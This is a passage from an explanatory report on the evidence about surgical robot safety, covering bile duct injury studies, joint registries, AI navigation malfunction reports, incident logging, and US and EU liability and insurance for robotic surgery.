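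A recall is firmer evidence of a fault, because the manufacturer has usually identified what is wrong. In 2021, Zimmer Biomet recalled the brain surgery software for its ROSA One robot because an error could put the arm in the wrong position. Hospitals often keep a recalled robot and install a software update or follow new instructions. The FDA puts a recall in class I if the fault could kill or seriously injure someone, and in class III if it is unlikely to do harm. The class describes how bad the harm could be, but not how many patients have been harmed. Counting recalls is a poor way to compare manufacturers, because a company that looks harder for faults will find more.

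### Bile duct injuries in Medicare patients

Cutting the main bile duct is one of the worst mistakes in gallbladder surgery, but it is rare. If keyhole surgery injured the duct in 2 of every 1,000 patients and robotic surgery in 4, a randomized trial would need nearly 12,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Insurance records can cover that many patients.

*Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Kalata, Thumma and colleagues, 2023) used claims to Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, to compare 25,084 robotic gallbladder removals from 2010 to 2019 with about a million keyhole ones. It counted a bile duct injury only if surgeons had to repair it within a year by joining the duct to the bowel. Other studies it cites found that 4.0% to 6.5% of patients die within 30 days of such repairs.

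The injury rate was 0.7% with the robot and 0.2% with keyhole surgery, after adjustment for age, sex, race, 29 other illnesses, diagnosis and year. The difference was 0.49 percentage points (95% interval 0.36 to 0.62), or about 5 extra injuries per 1,000 patients. About 20.5% of patients in each group had a complication of any kind within 30 days.

Adjustment works only for differences that appear in the records, and insurance claims do not show how inflamed a gallbladder was. The researchers therefore also used a method based on where patients lived. Surgeons in some regions had used robots more than those in others in the previous year, so two patients with equally inflamed gallbladders could have different chances of a robotic operation. If the regions are otherwise alike, the comparison is closer to a randomized one. Economists call the regional share of robotic operations an instrumental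 variable.

With this method the difference fell to 0.20 percentage points (0.04 to 0.36), or 2 extra injuries per 1,000 patients. This is probably the better estimate, but it could be wrong if regions that adopted robots early differed in other ways, such as how closely hospitals supervised new techniques.

### Objections to the Medicare study

The explanation that surgeons chose the robot for harder cases doesn't fit the Medicare patients very well. Those who had robotic surgery were more often obese, but they were more likely to have a planned operation (34% against 15%) and less likely to have an inflamed gallbladder (78% against 88%).

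Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, sorted Medicare patients into three levels of risk to test whether patient risk explained the difference in injuries. Bile duct injuries were about three times as common with the robot as with keyhole surgery at every level. Even low-risk patients had a higher injury rate with the robot (0.47%) than high-risk patients had with keyhole surgery (0.33%).

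This support is weaker than it seems because the study comes from the same university group and covers most of the same years. The three risk ratios were 3.14, 3.13 and 3.11, which is suspiciously close for groups with only about 80 robotic injuries among them. They look like the output of a model built on the assumption that the robot multiplies everyone's risk by the same amount. If so, they cannot test that assumption. The risk levels also predict complications and readmissions in general, and a frail patient can have a gallbladder that is simple to remove.

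Abou Assali, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *Robotic Care Outcomes Project (ROBOCOP) for elective cholecystectomy* that Kalata and colleagues ignored conversions to open surgery. The insurance claim for a converted keyhole operation may record it as open, which removes a case likely to involve an injury from the keyhole group. Surgeons convert about half as often with a robot, so this would make keyhole surgery look safer by comparison.

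The objection is sound, but it probably explains only part of the gap. Suppose surgeons converted 5% of keyhole operations and 2.5% of robotic ones to open surgery, and 4% of converted patients were injured. Counting those patients in their original groups would shrink the main estimate of the gap from about 5 per 1,000 to 4, and the smaller estimate from 2 to 1.

Surgeons' inexperience is a better explanation. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* (Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues, 2024) found that 87% of surgeons had done fewer than ten robotic gallbladder removals on Medicare patients, and that injuries became less common with experience. It estimated that a surgeon would need 300 to 450 robotic operations to match the keyhole injury rate. That estimate is shaky because the study included only 15,145 robotic operations, so at most 50 surgeons could have reached 300. The data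 also leave out younger patients, so they undercount surgeons' experience.

If beginners caused the extra injuries, the result is weak evidence about surgeons who have used the robot for years. The most common serious injury comes from mistaking the main bile duct for the cystic duct, according to Behind the Knife's *Journal review in minimally invasive surgery robotic cholecystectomy and bile duct injury*, and steadier instruments do not prevent that mistake.

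### Later studies for and against

A newer study of 379,970 Medicare patients again found more than double the risk of bile duct injury with robotic surgery, according to Feedbagel's *Robotic Gallbladder Surgery Carries Double the Risk of Bile Duct Injury*. The share of operations done with robots rose from 9.2% in 2020 to 22.4% in 2023, so the excess risk had not disappeared as robots became more common.

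OR Manager's *Robotic-assisted cholecystectomy raises complication risk in acute care despite similar injury rates* (2025) describes a study of more than 844,000 urgent gallbladder removals in privately insured patients. Bile duct injuries were about equally common with and without the robot, but the robotic patients had more complications and longer hospital stays.

Robotic surgery did better in other studies. Abou Assali and colleagues found no bile duct injuries in 23,684 planned robotic operations and 15 in 93,087 keyhole ones. They report an odds ratio of 0.00 with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.00, which cannot be right, because the true robotic rate could still be 1.3 per 10,000, not far below the keyhole rate of 1.6. The data came from a database that Intuitive runs and hospitals choose to join, and some of the researchers work for the company.

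The Mayo Clinic's study addresses the main objections better because it adjusted for surgeons' experience and, in patients with acute inflammation, for disease severity. The American College of Surgeons' *Robotic Cholecystectomy May Reduce Bile Duct Injury in Complex Cases* (2026) reports bile duct injury rates of 0.65% with the robot and 1.02% with keyhole surgery among 23,513 patients. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the robotic group had 23 injuries, all within one hospital system.

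STITCHES's *Robotic cholecystectomy linked to fewer bile duct injuries in Texas data* (December 2026) reported 0.27 bile duct injuries per 1,000 robotic operations and 0.79 per 1,000 keyhole ones. The study counted only 20 injuries, about three of them in robotic operations, and did not adjust these rates for differences between patients.

| Study | Injuries counted | Robot, per 1,000 | Keyhole, per 1,000 |
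|---|---|---|---|
| Kalata and colleagues | Major repair within a year | 7 | 2 |
| Mullens and colleagues | Major repair within a year | 7.2 | 2.3 |
| American College of Surgeons (Mayo Clinic) | Injuries graded on a standard scale | 6.5 | 10.2 |
| Abou Assali and colleagues | Diagnosis codes in hospital records | 0 | 0.16 |
| STITCHES (Texas) | Injuries found before the patient went home | 0.27 | 0.79 |

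The keyhole rates differ more than 60-fold, so these studies are clearly counting different things. The Mayo Clinic's figures probably include smaller leaks that need no major repair. The Texas study missed injuries that doctors found after the patient had gone home, and the Intuitive database may have missed many too.

Kalata and colleagues were probably right that robotic surgery injured more bile ducts in the 2010s, when most surgeons were new to it, though the true excess may be closer to 2 per 1,000 than 5. Among experienced surgeons, the evidence tends to favor the robot. Painter (2026), in *Robotic cholecystectomy benefits high-risk and higher-BMI patients but costs more*, summarizes a comparison limited to surgeons proficient in both methods, who had fewer conversions and serious complications with the robot, mainly in difficult cases and heavier patients. Leaner patients with easier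 gallbladders did no better with the robot, so they are poor candidates for a surgeon's first robotic operations.

### Joint registries

A joint registry records each replacement and any later operation to change the implant, called a revision. Revisions are rare in the first year, so researchers would expect about four in a trial the size of RACER-Knee, which had 339 patients.

*Early revision rate in robotic-assisted versus conventional total knee arthroplasty* (Alakylä, Sylvestersson and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,318 knees in Finland's registry that were replaced with the Mako robot between April 2021 and May 2023. The researchers matched each with a similar knee replaced without a robot, using the same family of implants. Within a year, surgeons had revised 10 of the robotic knees (0.8%) and 17 of the others (1.3%). The hazard ratio was 0.61 (95% interval 0.28 to 1.34), so the result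 is consistent with anything from the robot cutting the revision rate by nearly three-quarters to raising it by a third.

The robotic group had fewer revisions for infection (4 against 14), which is surprising because its operations took longer and needed more equipment in the room. Only four hospitals used the robot, so lower infection rates at those hospitals could explain the difference. Revisions for other reasons were more common in the robotic group (6 against 3), but the numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion.

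The Finnish researchers also cite data from Australia's national registry, which show no difference in revision rates between robotic and conventional knees. *Data Resource Profile* (Zhou, Wall and colleagues, 2025) describes how that registry works. Neither the Finnish nor the Australian result shows that the robot makes knees last longer. Half of the Finnish robotic knees were followed for less than a year, and implants that loosen or wear out usually do so much later.

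These findings do not apply to hip replacements. Dislocation is a common reason for early revision, and a robot that positions the socket more accurately might prevent some dislocations. Registries therefore need to report robot-assisted hip replacements separately, by model of robot and by reason for revision.

### The warnings about cancer surgery

In February 2019, soon after the first results of the LACC trial on cervical cancer, the FDA warned about robots in mastectomy and other cancer surgery. Few of LACC's patients had robotic operations.

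Melamed, Margul and colleagues (2018) used a cancer registry to study 2,461 US women who had a radical hysterectomy for early cervical cancer. An estimated 9.1% of the women who had minimally invasive surgery died within four years, compared with 5.3% of those who had open surgery. About four in five of the minimally invasive operations were robotic, so the registry gives more direct evidence about robots than LACC does. The women were not randomly assigned to a type of surgery, but the result agrees with that of LACC, a randomized trial, so patient selection is less likely to explain it.

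There was much less evidence on mastectomy. Kalata and colleagues write that studies had suggested worse cancer outcomes after robotic breast surgery, but they cite only the FDA's warning, which was about a lack of evidence rather than findings of harm.

### Reports on an AI navigation system

Acclarent's TruDi is a navigation system for sinus surgery. It shows where an instrument is inside the patient's head, but the surgeon moves the instrument, so TruDi is not a robot. In 2021 the company announced that it had added machine learning to the software.

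According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in about three years before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterward. Counting up to the investigation's publication in February 2026, the rate rose from about 3 reports a year to more than 20.

A rise that large deserves investigation, but it does not show that AI caused the injuries. Hospitals may have used TruDi much more often after 2021, or started reporting problems they had previously ignored. The company may also have changed other parts of the system. One patient has sued, and according to the AI Incident Database (2026), Acclarent and its later owner Integra deny a causal connection.

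*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* used MAUDE's own categories to sort reports into 27 broad types of problem. The software category includes both conventional programs and AI, so a count of software problems cannot show how many involved machine learning.

A single detailed report can sometimes reveal more than a hundred vague ones. For example, if a saved screen showed the instrument in the sinus but a scan showed damage elsewhere, investigators would have good evidence that the displayed position was wrong. To check whether a bad registration or a software update caused the error, they could run the recorded tracking data through the old and new software. If only the new version misplaced the instrument, the update would be the likely cause.

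### A registry for autonomous functions

That test is possible only if somebody kept the data. In 2016, Alemzadeh and colleagues called for better incident logging, and the need is greater when a robot chooses some of its own movements. A registry for such robots would need at least the following.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Every operation, including uneventful ones | To calculate rates |
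| Exact version of the software and the learned policy | To see whether an update changed the risk |
| Who or what controlled each movement | To separate the surgeon's errors from the robot's |
| The approved plan and any changes to it | To separate bad plans from bad execution |
| Alarms, stops and overrides, with times | To find mistakes that the surgeon caught |
| Video matched to the instruments' positions | To see what happened and why |
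| The surgeon's experience with that function | To measure the learning curve |
| The patient's condition, and results for at least a year | To compare similar patients and find late injuries |

The registry should keep the log from the minutes before an injury, as well as the mode at the moment of injury. If a robot steers toward an artery and hands control to the surgeon half a second before contact, the mode at the moment of injury will be recorded as human control. The registry should also count a patient in the autonomous group if the surgeon planned to use the autonomous function, even if the surgeon finished by hand. Otherwise it will have the same problem with conversions as the Medicare study.

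Overrides, when a surgeon steps in to correct the robot, can reveal a dangerous update long before injuries do. Suppose a robot makes a serious mistake in 20 of every 1,000 operations, and the surgeon catches 19 of them. If an update doubles the mistakes to 40 and the surgeon catches 38, injuries rise from 1 to 2 per 1,000. Researchers would need about 23,500 operations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. Overrides would rise from 19 to 38 per 1,000, and researchers would need only about 1,200 operations with each version to have the same chance of detecting it.

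Finland's joint registry is a good model for other registries. Reporting is mandatory, and each patient's national identity number links the first operation to any later one, even at another hospital. The registry captures more than 98% of first knee replacements and 92% to 95% of revisions. A manufacturer's database that hospitals join voluntarily cannot match that coverage. An independent body should hold the data, since the manufacturer has an interest in the results.

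Overrides still need interpretation, because a nervous surgeon may stop a robot that was about to do the right thing, and a trusting one may let a mistake pass. Specialists could watch the video of each override and judge whether it was necessary, ideally without knowing which software version was running. They should also watch a random sample of operations without overrides, which may contain mistakes the surgeon didn't notice.

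## Who is liable when a surgical robot harms a patient?

In the United States, a patient injured in a robotic operation can sue the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer, but must show what each did wrong. The case against the surgeon weakens as robots become more autonomous, and US law may protect the manufacturers of the most autonomous robots from many claims. In the European Union, rules that apply from December 9, 2026 make it easier to win a case against the manufacturer.

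### Whom a patient can sue

To win a negligence claim against a surgeon, the patient must show that the surgeon fell below the standard of a reasonably competent surgeon and that this caused the injury. A bad result alone does not prove negligence, because careful surgeons sometimes injure patients. Another surgeon usually has to testify about what a competent one would have done. In a robotic operation, the mistake might be choosing an unsuitable patient, operating with too little practice, or carrying on after the robot has begun to fail.

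A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees, such as the nurse who attaches the instruments. Many US surgeons are not hospital employees, so the hospital may not have to pay for their mistakes. It can still be liable for its own negligence, such as maintaining the robot poorly or letting an untrained surgeon use it.

A patient who sues the manufacturer usually alleges one of three defects. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the design in a particular robot, such as a badly fitted cable. A design defect affects every robot of that model, and in many states the patient has to show that a safer design was practical. A fault in a learned policy would normally be a design defect, since every copy has it. The third defect is an inadequate warning.

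### Warning the doctor, and the hospital too

Medical device manufacturers do not normally have to warn patients directly. Under the "learned intermediary" rule, they can instead warn the doctor, who knows the patient and can judge which risks matter.

The rule works only if the doctor's judgment is independent. In *Dickson v. Dexcom Inc*, a case in the US District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, a woman began using a glucose monitor while pregnant on her doctor's advice, although the user guide warned against this. The manufacturer had paid the doctor more than $145,000 between 2019 and 2022. Surgeons who learn to use a robot on the manufacturer's course also have ties to the company, though usually smaller ones.

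In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court considered whether it is enough for a manufacturer to warn the surgeon. Fred Taylor had his prostate removed with a da Vinci robot at Harrison Medical Center in 2008. His surgeon had done 80 to 100 open prostate removals but only two with the robot, both under supervision. Intuitive advised surgeons to start with simple cases and to avoid patients who had a body mass index of 30 or more or had already had lower abdominal surgery. Taylor's index was 39, and he had had three such operations. Because of his weight, the surgeon also did not follow Intuitive's advice to tilt patients steeply head down.

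Taylor's rectum tore during the operation. He was left incontinent and unable to walk without help, and he died about four years later. The surgeon, his practice and the hospital settled before the trial, which left Intuitive as the only defendant. The jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning the surgeon.

The Washington Supreme Court threw out that verdict and ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital. State law requires warnings "with the product", which the hospital had bought. The court reasoned that a hospital needs to know a robot's risks to decide which surgeons may use it. Harrison required two supervised operations and other hospitals in the state required three or four, but experts testified that surgeons become confident only after 150 to 250. The court also held that a manufacturer is strictly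 liable for inadequate warnings, so the patient does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

Intuitive could have met the new duty by sending the hospital the warnings it had already written for surgeons, so the duty is hardly a burden. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, nevertheless calls the decision a "significant and unwarranted expansion" of the duty to warn. Morrison Foerster, in *Expanding Duties, Eroding Protections*, expects few other states to follow the decision.

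Patients have a harder time showing that a warning to the hospital would have changed anything. Taylor's family would have to persuade a new jury that Harrison, if warned, would have demanded more practice or stopped the operation. The court also let the jury consider whether the surgeon's negligence cut off Intuitive's liability. A manufacturer that gives clear advice therefore has a good defense when a surgeon ignores it.

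### Proving what caused the injury

A patient may lose a lawsuit even when the robot obviously malfunctioned. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (Third Circuit, 2010), a da Vinci robot displayed error messages during Roland Mracek's prostate operation in 2005. Neither the surgical team nor a company representative could get it working, so the surgeon finished with ordinary keyhole instruments. A week later Mracek was in the hospital with blood in his urine, and he was left with erectile dysfunction and severe groin pain.

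Pennsylvania law lets a patient prove a defect indirectly, by showing that the machine malfunctioned and ruling out misuse and other likely causes. Mracek submitted no expert report, arguing that a jury could easily understand a robot that showed errors and stopped working. He offered his own testimony and that of two doctors who had treated him.

The trial court ruled for Intuitive without a trial, and the appeals court agreed. Besides the missing expert report, the appeals judges cited the lack of any evidence from which a jury could infer that the malfunction had caused the injuries. Mracek's urologist had given no opinion on the cause. Erectile dysfunction is common after prostate removal by any method, so an expert would have had to explain why the breakdown was a more likely cause than the operation itself, perhaps because the delay or the change of instruments had damaged a nerve.

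The decision does not bind later courts, but other patients face the same difficulty. A patient under anesthesia cannot see what happens during the operation, and the manufacturer usually understands the robot's records better than anyone else.

### Consent to a new machine

A patient can also claim that the surgeon did not explain the risks properly. *VI ZR 323/04* (2006), a decision of the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, concerns a woman who received an artificial hip in 1995 with the help of Robodoc, the bone-milling robot. The implant was placed exactly, but the five-and-a-half-hour operation damaged a nerve, and she had lasting trouble with her leg and foot.

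The court found no mistake in the operation or in the decision to offer Robodoc, but it faulted what the doctors had told her. They had said that the method was new and explained its known advantages and drawbacks, but had not warned her that it might carry risks nobody yet knew about. The court held that doctors must give this warning expressly when they use a new method, so that the patient can choose between known dangers and partly unknown ones.

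She still lost. Her doctors had warned her about nerve damage, though as a risk of the ordinary operation, and she had accepted that risk. The court reasoned that their failure to mention other risks did not matter because those risks had not injured her.

This limits how much the rule would help patients operated on by an autonomous robot. Surgeons already warn gallbladder patients that the bile duct may be injured. If a robot then cut the duct, a German patient might lose a consent claim even if nobody had mentioned the robot's unknown risks. A patient would have a better claim if the injury were one that only the robot could cause, or if the surgeon never said that a robot would do the cutting. In May 2021 the same court considered new methods again, in a case about a device with little clinical testing. *Haftung bei Neulandmethode* (2022) discusses that case.

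Some US states require surgeons to tell patients what a reasonable doctor would disclose, while others require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know. Under either test, a surgeon offering an autonomous robot should tell the patient which steps the robot performs by itself, how many people it has operated on, how often the surgeon has used it and what the alternatives are. Signing a consent form does not excuse a surgeon's carelessness or a defect in the robot.

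### How federal law can block a claim

Preemption is the rule by which US federal law can bar a claim under state law. Since 1976, federal law has prohibited states from imposing safety requirements on a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Most claims against manufacturers rest on state law, so courts have had to decide whether a verdict that a device was unsafe amounts to such a requirement.

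Liability depends largely on how the device reached the market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FD&C Act)* (2026). In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman needed emergency surgery after part of her pacemaker, which had 510(k) clearance, allegedly failed. The Supreme Court let her claims go ahead because the FDA had only found the pacemaker equivalent to an older one and had not required any particular design. The FDA's general rules on labeling and manufacturing did not block her claims either, because they were not specific to pacemakers.

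In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter ruptured in a patient's artery and he needed emergency bypass surgery. The catheter had premarket approval (PMA), so the FDA had reviewed its safety, and the manufacturer had to make it almost exactly as approved. The Supreme Court held that the approval imposed federal requirements on that specific device, and that a state's ordinary liability rules would add to them. The Court therefore barred the patient's claims about design, labeling and manufacture.

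A patient can still sue over a device with premarket approval (PMA) if the manufacturer broke a federal requirement and state law imposes a matching duty. Lawyers call this a "parallel" claim. Some courts have allowed patients to argue that a company failed to report injuries and malfunctions to the FDA.

Trial judges apply these rules differently. In November 2025 a New York magistrate judge recommended dismissing most claims against the manufacturer of a cochlear implant, according to Faegre Drinker's *NY Federal Court Ruling Strengthens FDA Preemption for Class III Device Manufacturers* (2025). Six months later a Maryland judge let many claims about another PMA device go ahead, including one that the company had failed to provide proper training. If other courts agreed, the training claim could matter a great deal to patients of surgical robots. Reed Smith's *DiToto Is a Total Mess* objects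 that the judge started from a presumption against preemption, which the Supreme Court has abandoned where a statute expressly addresses preemption. The firm writes from the manufacturers' side, but its objection looks sound.

A Supreme Court decision about weedkiller may narrow the gap further. In *Monsanto v. Durnell*, decided 7–2 on June 25, 2026, the Court held that federal law bars claims over a missing cancer warning if the Environmental Protection Agency approved the label without one (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). The Court relied heavily on *Riegel* because the pesticide and medical device statutes use nearly the same words. It also rejected the argument that new evidence after approval could revive such a claim.

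Reed Smith's *More on Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) argues that the decision should end many parallel claims about devices, including those based on the FDA's general manufacturing rules. That is plausible but not settled, since the majority did not say when a parallel claim survives. The bigger worry for patients who have robotic surgery is that, if a registry revealed a danger after approval, they might be unable to argue that the manufacturer should have added a warning the FDA had not required.

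### Stricter review, weaker claims

Da Vinci came to market through the 510(k) route, and preemption did not decide either Taylor's case or Mracek's. A robot that clips and cuts vessels without waiting for a surgeon's approval would be better suited to PMA, but PMA would also give its manufacturer much broader protection from patients' claims.

Preemption protects only the manufacturer, so the patient could still sue the surgeon and the hospital. But if the robot cut too fast for anyone to react, the surgeon may have done nothing wrong. The patient's best chance would be to show that the manufacturer broke the terms of its approval, for instance by releasing a retrained policy that had fallen short of the pass marks in its change control plan. If the policy met every requirement and the robot still cut the wrong duct, the patient might have no claim against anyone.

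The usual argument for preemption is that the FDA weighs a device's benefits for all patients, whereas a jury sees only the patient the device injured. This argument is fair when the FDA has good evidence about the harm. It is weaker for rare failures of an autonomous robot, which the FDA might never have considered because they did not occur in the trial.

### The unsettled position of De Novo devices

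Versius, Ottava and AquaBeam reached the US market through De Novo authorization, a route that no Supreme Court decision covers. In a blog post, Tauber (2024) describes *Dickson*, the glucose monitor case, as the first ruling that De Novo authorization can block patients' claims. The plaintiff said she crashed her car because her monitor had failed to alert her to dangerously low blood sugar. The court held that the FDA's special controls for such monitors were specific federal requirements, and that her claims would add to them. It let her rewrite the claim about warnings but later found that federal law preempted the new version too, according to a second post by Tauber (2024).

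Other courts have been more cautious. A Georgia court considered the same monitor in 2021 but could not decide the question because the FDA had not yet published the controls as regulations. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *A De Novo Look at the FDA's De Novo Classification Process* describes another case, *Desch*, in which the judge declined to dismiss the claims at an early stage. In the law firm's view, De Novo authorization can block claims but does not do so automatically.

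Both sides have a reasonable argument. In a De Novo review, the FDA examines whether the device is safe and effective, which it had not done in *Lohr*. But special controls often specify what a manufacturer must test and disclose, not how to build the device. If the controls for a sewing robot required a study of leaks but did not mention cameras, a court could well decide that the FDA had never required the robot's particular camera system.

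The question could also affect robots with 510(k) clearance. Tauber cites a Utah court that found claims over a 510(k)-cleared device preempted because the device was subject to special controls. Hugo has 510(k) clearance and is subject to the special controls for the category that the FDA created for Versius. Medtronic could therefore try the same argument, although most courts still read *Lohr* as allowing claims over 510(k) devices.

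### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

EU law has made manufacturers liable for defective products since 1985, even if they were not careless, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains. Under the 1985 rules, patients had to prove the defect and that it caused their injury, and it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The EU replaced these rules in 2024. A CE mark does not protect a manufacturer from such claims the way premarket approval (PMA) can in the United States.

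Under the EU's new product liability rules, software and AI now count as products, and manufacturers are liable for defects that arise after the sale while the product is still under their control, including defects caused by missing security updates (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). A company that keeps retraining a robot's control policy would therefore be liable for a bad update to a robot it sold years earlier.

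The new directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can presume a defect if an obvious malfunction, such as an arm that swings by itself, caused the injury during foreseeable use. If the product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court can presume that the defect caused the injury.

Another presumption could matter more for learned policies. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove the case, even after the manufacturer has disclosed its evidence, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided that the patient shows that whatever is presumed is likely. A policy made up of millions of numbers can make proof this difficult. The manufacturer can still try to rebut the presumption, perhaps by using its records to show that the surgeon was controlling the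 instrument.

A 2015 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice may also help injured patients. It held that if a group of pacemakers or implantable defibrillators has an abnormal risk of failure, all of them can count as defective, even if nobody has shown that a particular one is faulty. The same reasoning could apply to robots running the same version of a learned policy, which have at least as much in common as the devices in such a group.

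In most of the countries that Freeman and colleagues cover, manufacturers can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Germany, Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands chose to keep this defense, but Finland's draft law did not include it. A robot manufacturer might argue that it could not have foreseen how its policy would behave with a very unusual bile duct. That argument should fail if testing on more varied anatomy would have revealed the problem, because the defect would then have been discoverable.

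The new rules apply to products put on the market from December 9, 2026, so robots already in hospitals generally stay under the old ones. The directive has no direct effect, so each country has to write it into national law. In June 2026, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reported that many had made little progress. By August, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws, and eight other countries had published bills, according to Freeman and colleagues. Germany's parliament first debated its bill in March, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026). Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports that the new German law covers software and AI systems from December 9. Patients in countries that miss the deadline will mostly have to rely on the old law until their parliaments act.

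The directive covers manufacturers and some other companies in the supply chain, but not a surgeon's or hospital's negligence. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after governments and the European Parliament failed to make progress. A patient who blames the hospital for using an AI robot carelessly therefore still depends on national law, which varies a good deal.

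### One injury, three machines

If the main bile duct is cut by mistake during a routine gallbladder removal, who pays depends on which kind of machine made the cut.

With a telemanipulator such as da Vinci, the surgeon controlled the cut. The best evidence is the camera video, which other surgeons can watch to judge whether the operating surgeon cleared away enough tissue to tell the two ducts apart. The robot's log can show whether the scissors followed the surgeon's hand. If they did, the surgeon's insurer would probably pay. The hospital might share the cost if it had let a beginner operate alone. The manufacturer would risk liability mainly if the scissors had moved without a command or if its warnings were inadequate.

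No robot yet removes gallbladders by carrying out an approved plan, so the second case is hypothetical. The surgeon marks where to cut on a camera image, approves the plan, then watches the robot make the cut. Investigators would compare the approved plan with the tool's recorded path and the position of the ducts. If the surgeon marked the wrong duct and the robot followed the mark, the surgeon's insurer would probably pay. If the software had suggested the mark, the manufacturer might have to share the cost. If the surgeon marked the right duct but a registration error put the scissors 3 mm away, the claim against the manufacturer would be stronger, unless the staff had skipped a check.

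In the third case, the robot identifies the duct and cuts it under a learned policy. The surgeon has a stop button, but the robot moves so fast that the surgeon has almost no chance of pressing it in time. Investigators would need the video, the log and the exact version of the software. They could then run the recorded images through that software to see whether it picked the wrong duct again.

Even if the robot repeated the mistake, that would not by itself prove a defect. The manufacturer could argue that surgeons make the same mistake, and that its robot makes it less often. The patient's best reply would be that a safer design was available. The robot could have paused for the surgeon to confirm the duct, adding only seconds to the operation. That argument would be hard to rebut if the robot had only 510(k) clearance. If it had premarket approval (PMA), federal law would probably bar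 the claim.

| | Surgeon moves the scissors | Robot follows an approved plan | Robot chooses its own movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had control | The surgeon | The surgeon until approval, then the robot | The robot, with a surgeon watching |
| Best evidence | Video and the log of hand movements | Plan, registration record and tool path | Video, log and a rerun of the same software |
| Who would probably pay in the US | The surgeon's insurer | The surgeon's insurer for a bad plan, the manufacturer for a bad cut | The manufacturer after 510(k) clearance; perhaps nobody after PMA |
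| Who would probably pay in the EU | The surgeon's or hospital's insurer | The same as in the US, but with easier proof against the manufacturer | The manufacturer |

The third case also assumes that the surgeon used the robot properly. A surgeon who used it on the kind of patient the manufacturer had advised against, as Taylor's surgeon did, could still be liable for an injury that the robot caused by itself.

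### Proposals for reform

One proposal is to make the manufacturer strictly liable for harm done by an autonomous robot, because it knows the robot's control policy best, can improve it and can spread the cost over every robot it sells. EU law comes close to this, but a patient must still establish a defect, though a presumption can help. Making the manufacturer liable for every injury, even without a defect, would also make it pay for complications that occur in any operation, and might keep a robot off the market even if it injured fewer patients than surgeons do. In the United States, Congress would first have to change the preemption rule for devices with PMA. A 2009 bill to do so never passed.

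Shared enterprise liability treats the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer as a single defendant. The patient proves that the operation caused the injury, and the three split the damages. This would help most when nobody can tell whether the surgeon or the robot was at fault. However, a careful surgeon may have to pay for a badly trained robot's errors, or a good manufacturer for a surgeon's carelessness. A simpler version would let the patient claim full damages from the hospital, which chose the robot, authorized the surgeon and holds many of the records. The hospital could then recover the manufacturer's share under the purchase contract, though a small hospital might have little power to negotiate the terms.

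A no-fault fund would pay patients without asking who was to blame. New Zealand compensates people for treatment injuries this way, and the United States has a fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose. A fund could pay patients sooner than a lawsuit would. At a hypothetical $250,000 for each cut bile duct, payments would average $500 per operation if the injury occurred in 2 of every 1,000 operations, and $1,750 if it occurred in 7. Financing the fund with a flat fee would give manufacturers little reason to make their robots safer, so the fee should rise and fall with each robot's safety record. Someone would still have to decide whether the treatment or the disease had caused the harm.

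Every other proposal would work better with mandatory recorders, although recorders would not settle who should pay. In Mracek's case, a detailed log might have shown what failed, but it could not have shown what caused his symptoms. Recorders could also supply the operating data that a registry of autonomous functions needs. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short. Under the new liability directive, patients generally have three years to sue after they learn of the injury, its cause and who is responsible, so a hospital could lawfully delete a log long before a patient asked for it.

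Recorders are the best first step, because they cost little compared with a robot and protect careful surgeons as well as patients. For robots that act too fast for a surgeon to intervene, letting patients claim from the hospital seems the fairest next step, since it leaves the technical dispute to the two parties best able to argue it.

### Insurance

As control moves from the surgeon to the machine, the cost of injuries should move from malpractice insurance to the manufacturer's product liability insurance. But a surgeon's policy typically covers professional services, and an insurer could dispute whether that includes a cut that the robot made and the surgeon could not have stopped. Hospitals and surgeons should settle this question in writing before they use such a robot.

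A patient who wins in court against a small manufacturer can still go unpaid if the company has gone bankrupt. EU device law requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to the device's risk and the company's size. US device law has no such general requirement, so a hospital there should check a manufacturer's insurance before buying its robot.

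Insurers will also find it hard to price cover for the first autonomous robots. Suppose a cut duct costs $500,000 in compensation. At 1 injury in 1,000 operations, the expected cost is $500 per operation. But a robot with no injuries in its first 300 operations could still have a true rate of 1 in 100, which would make the expected cost $5,000. An insurer may therefore base its premium on the higher rate until the robot has a longer record.
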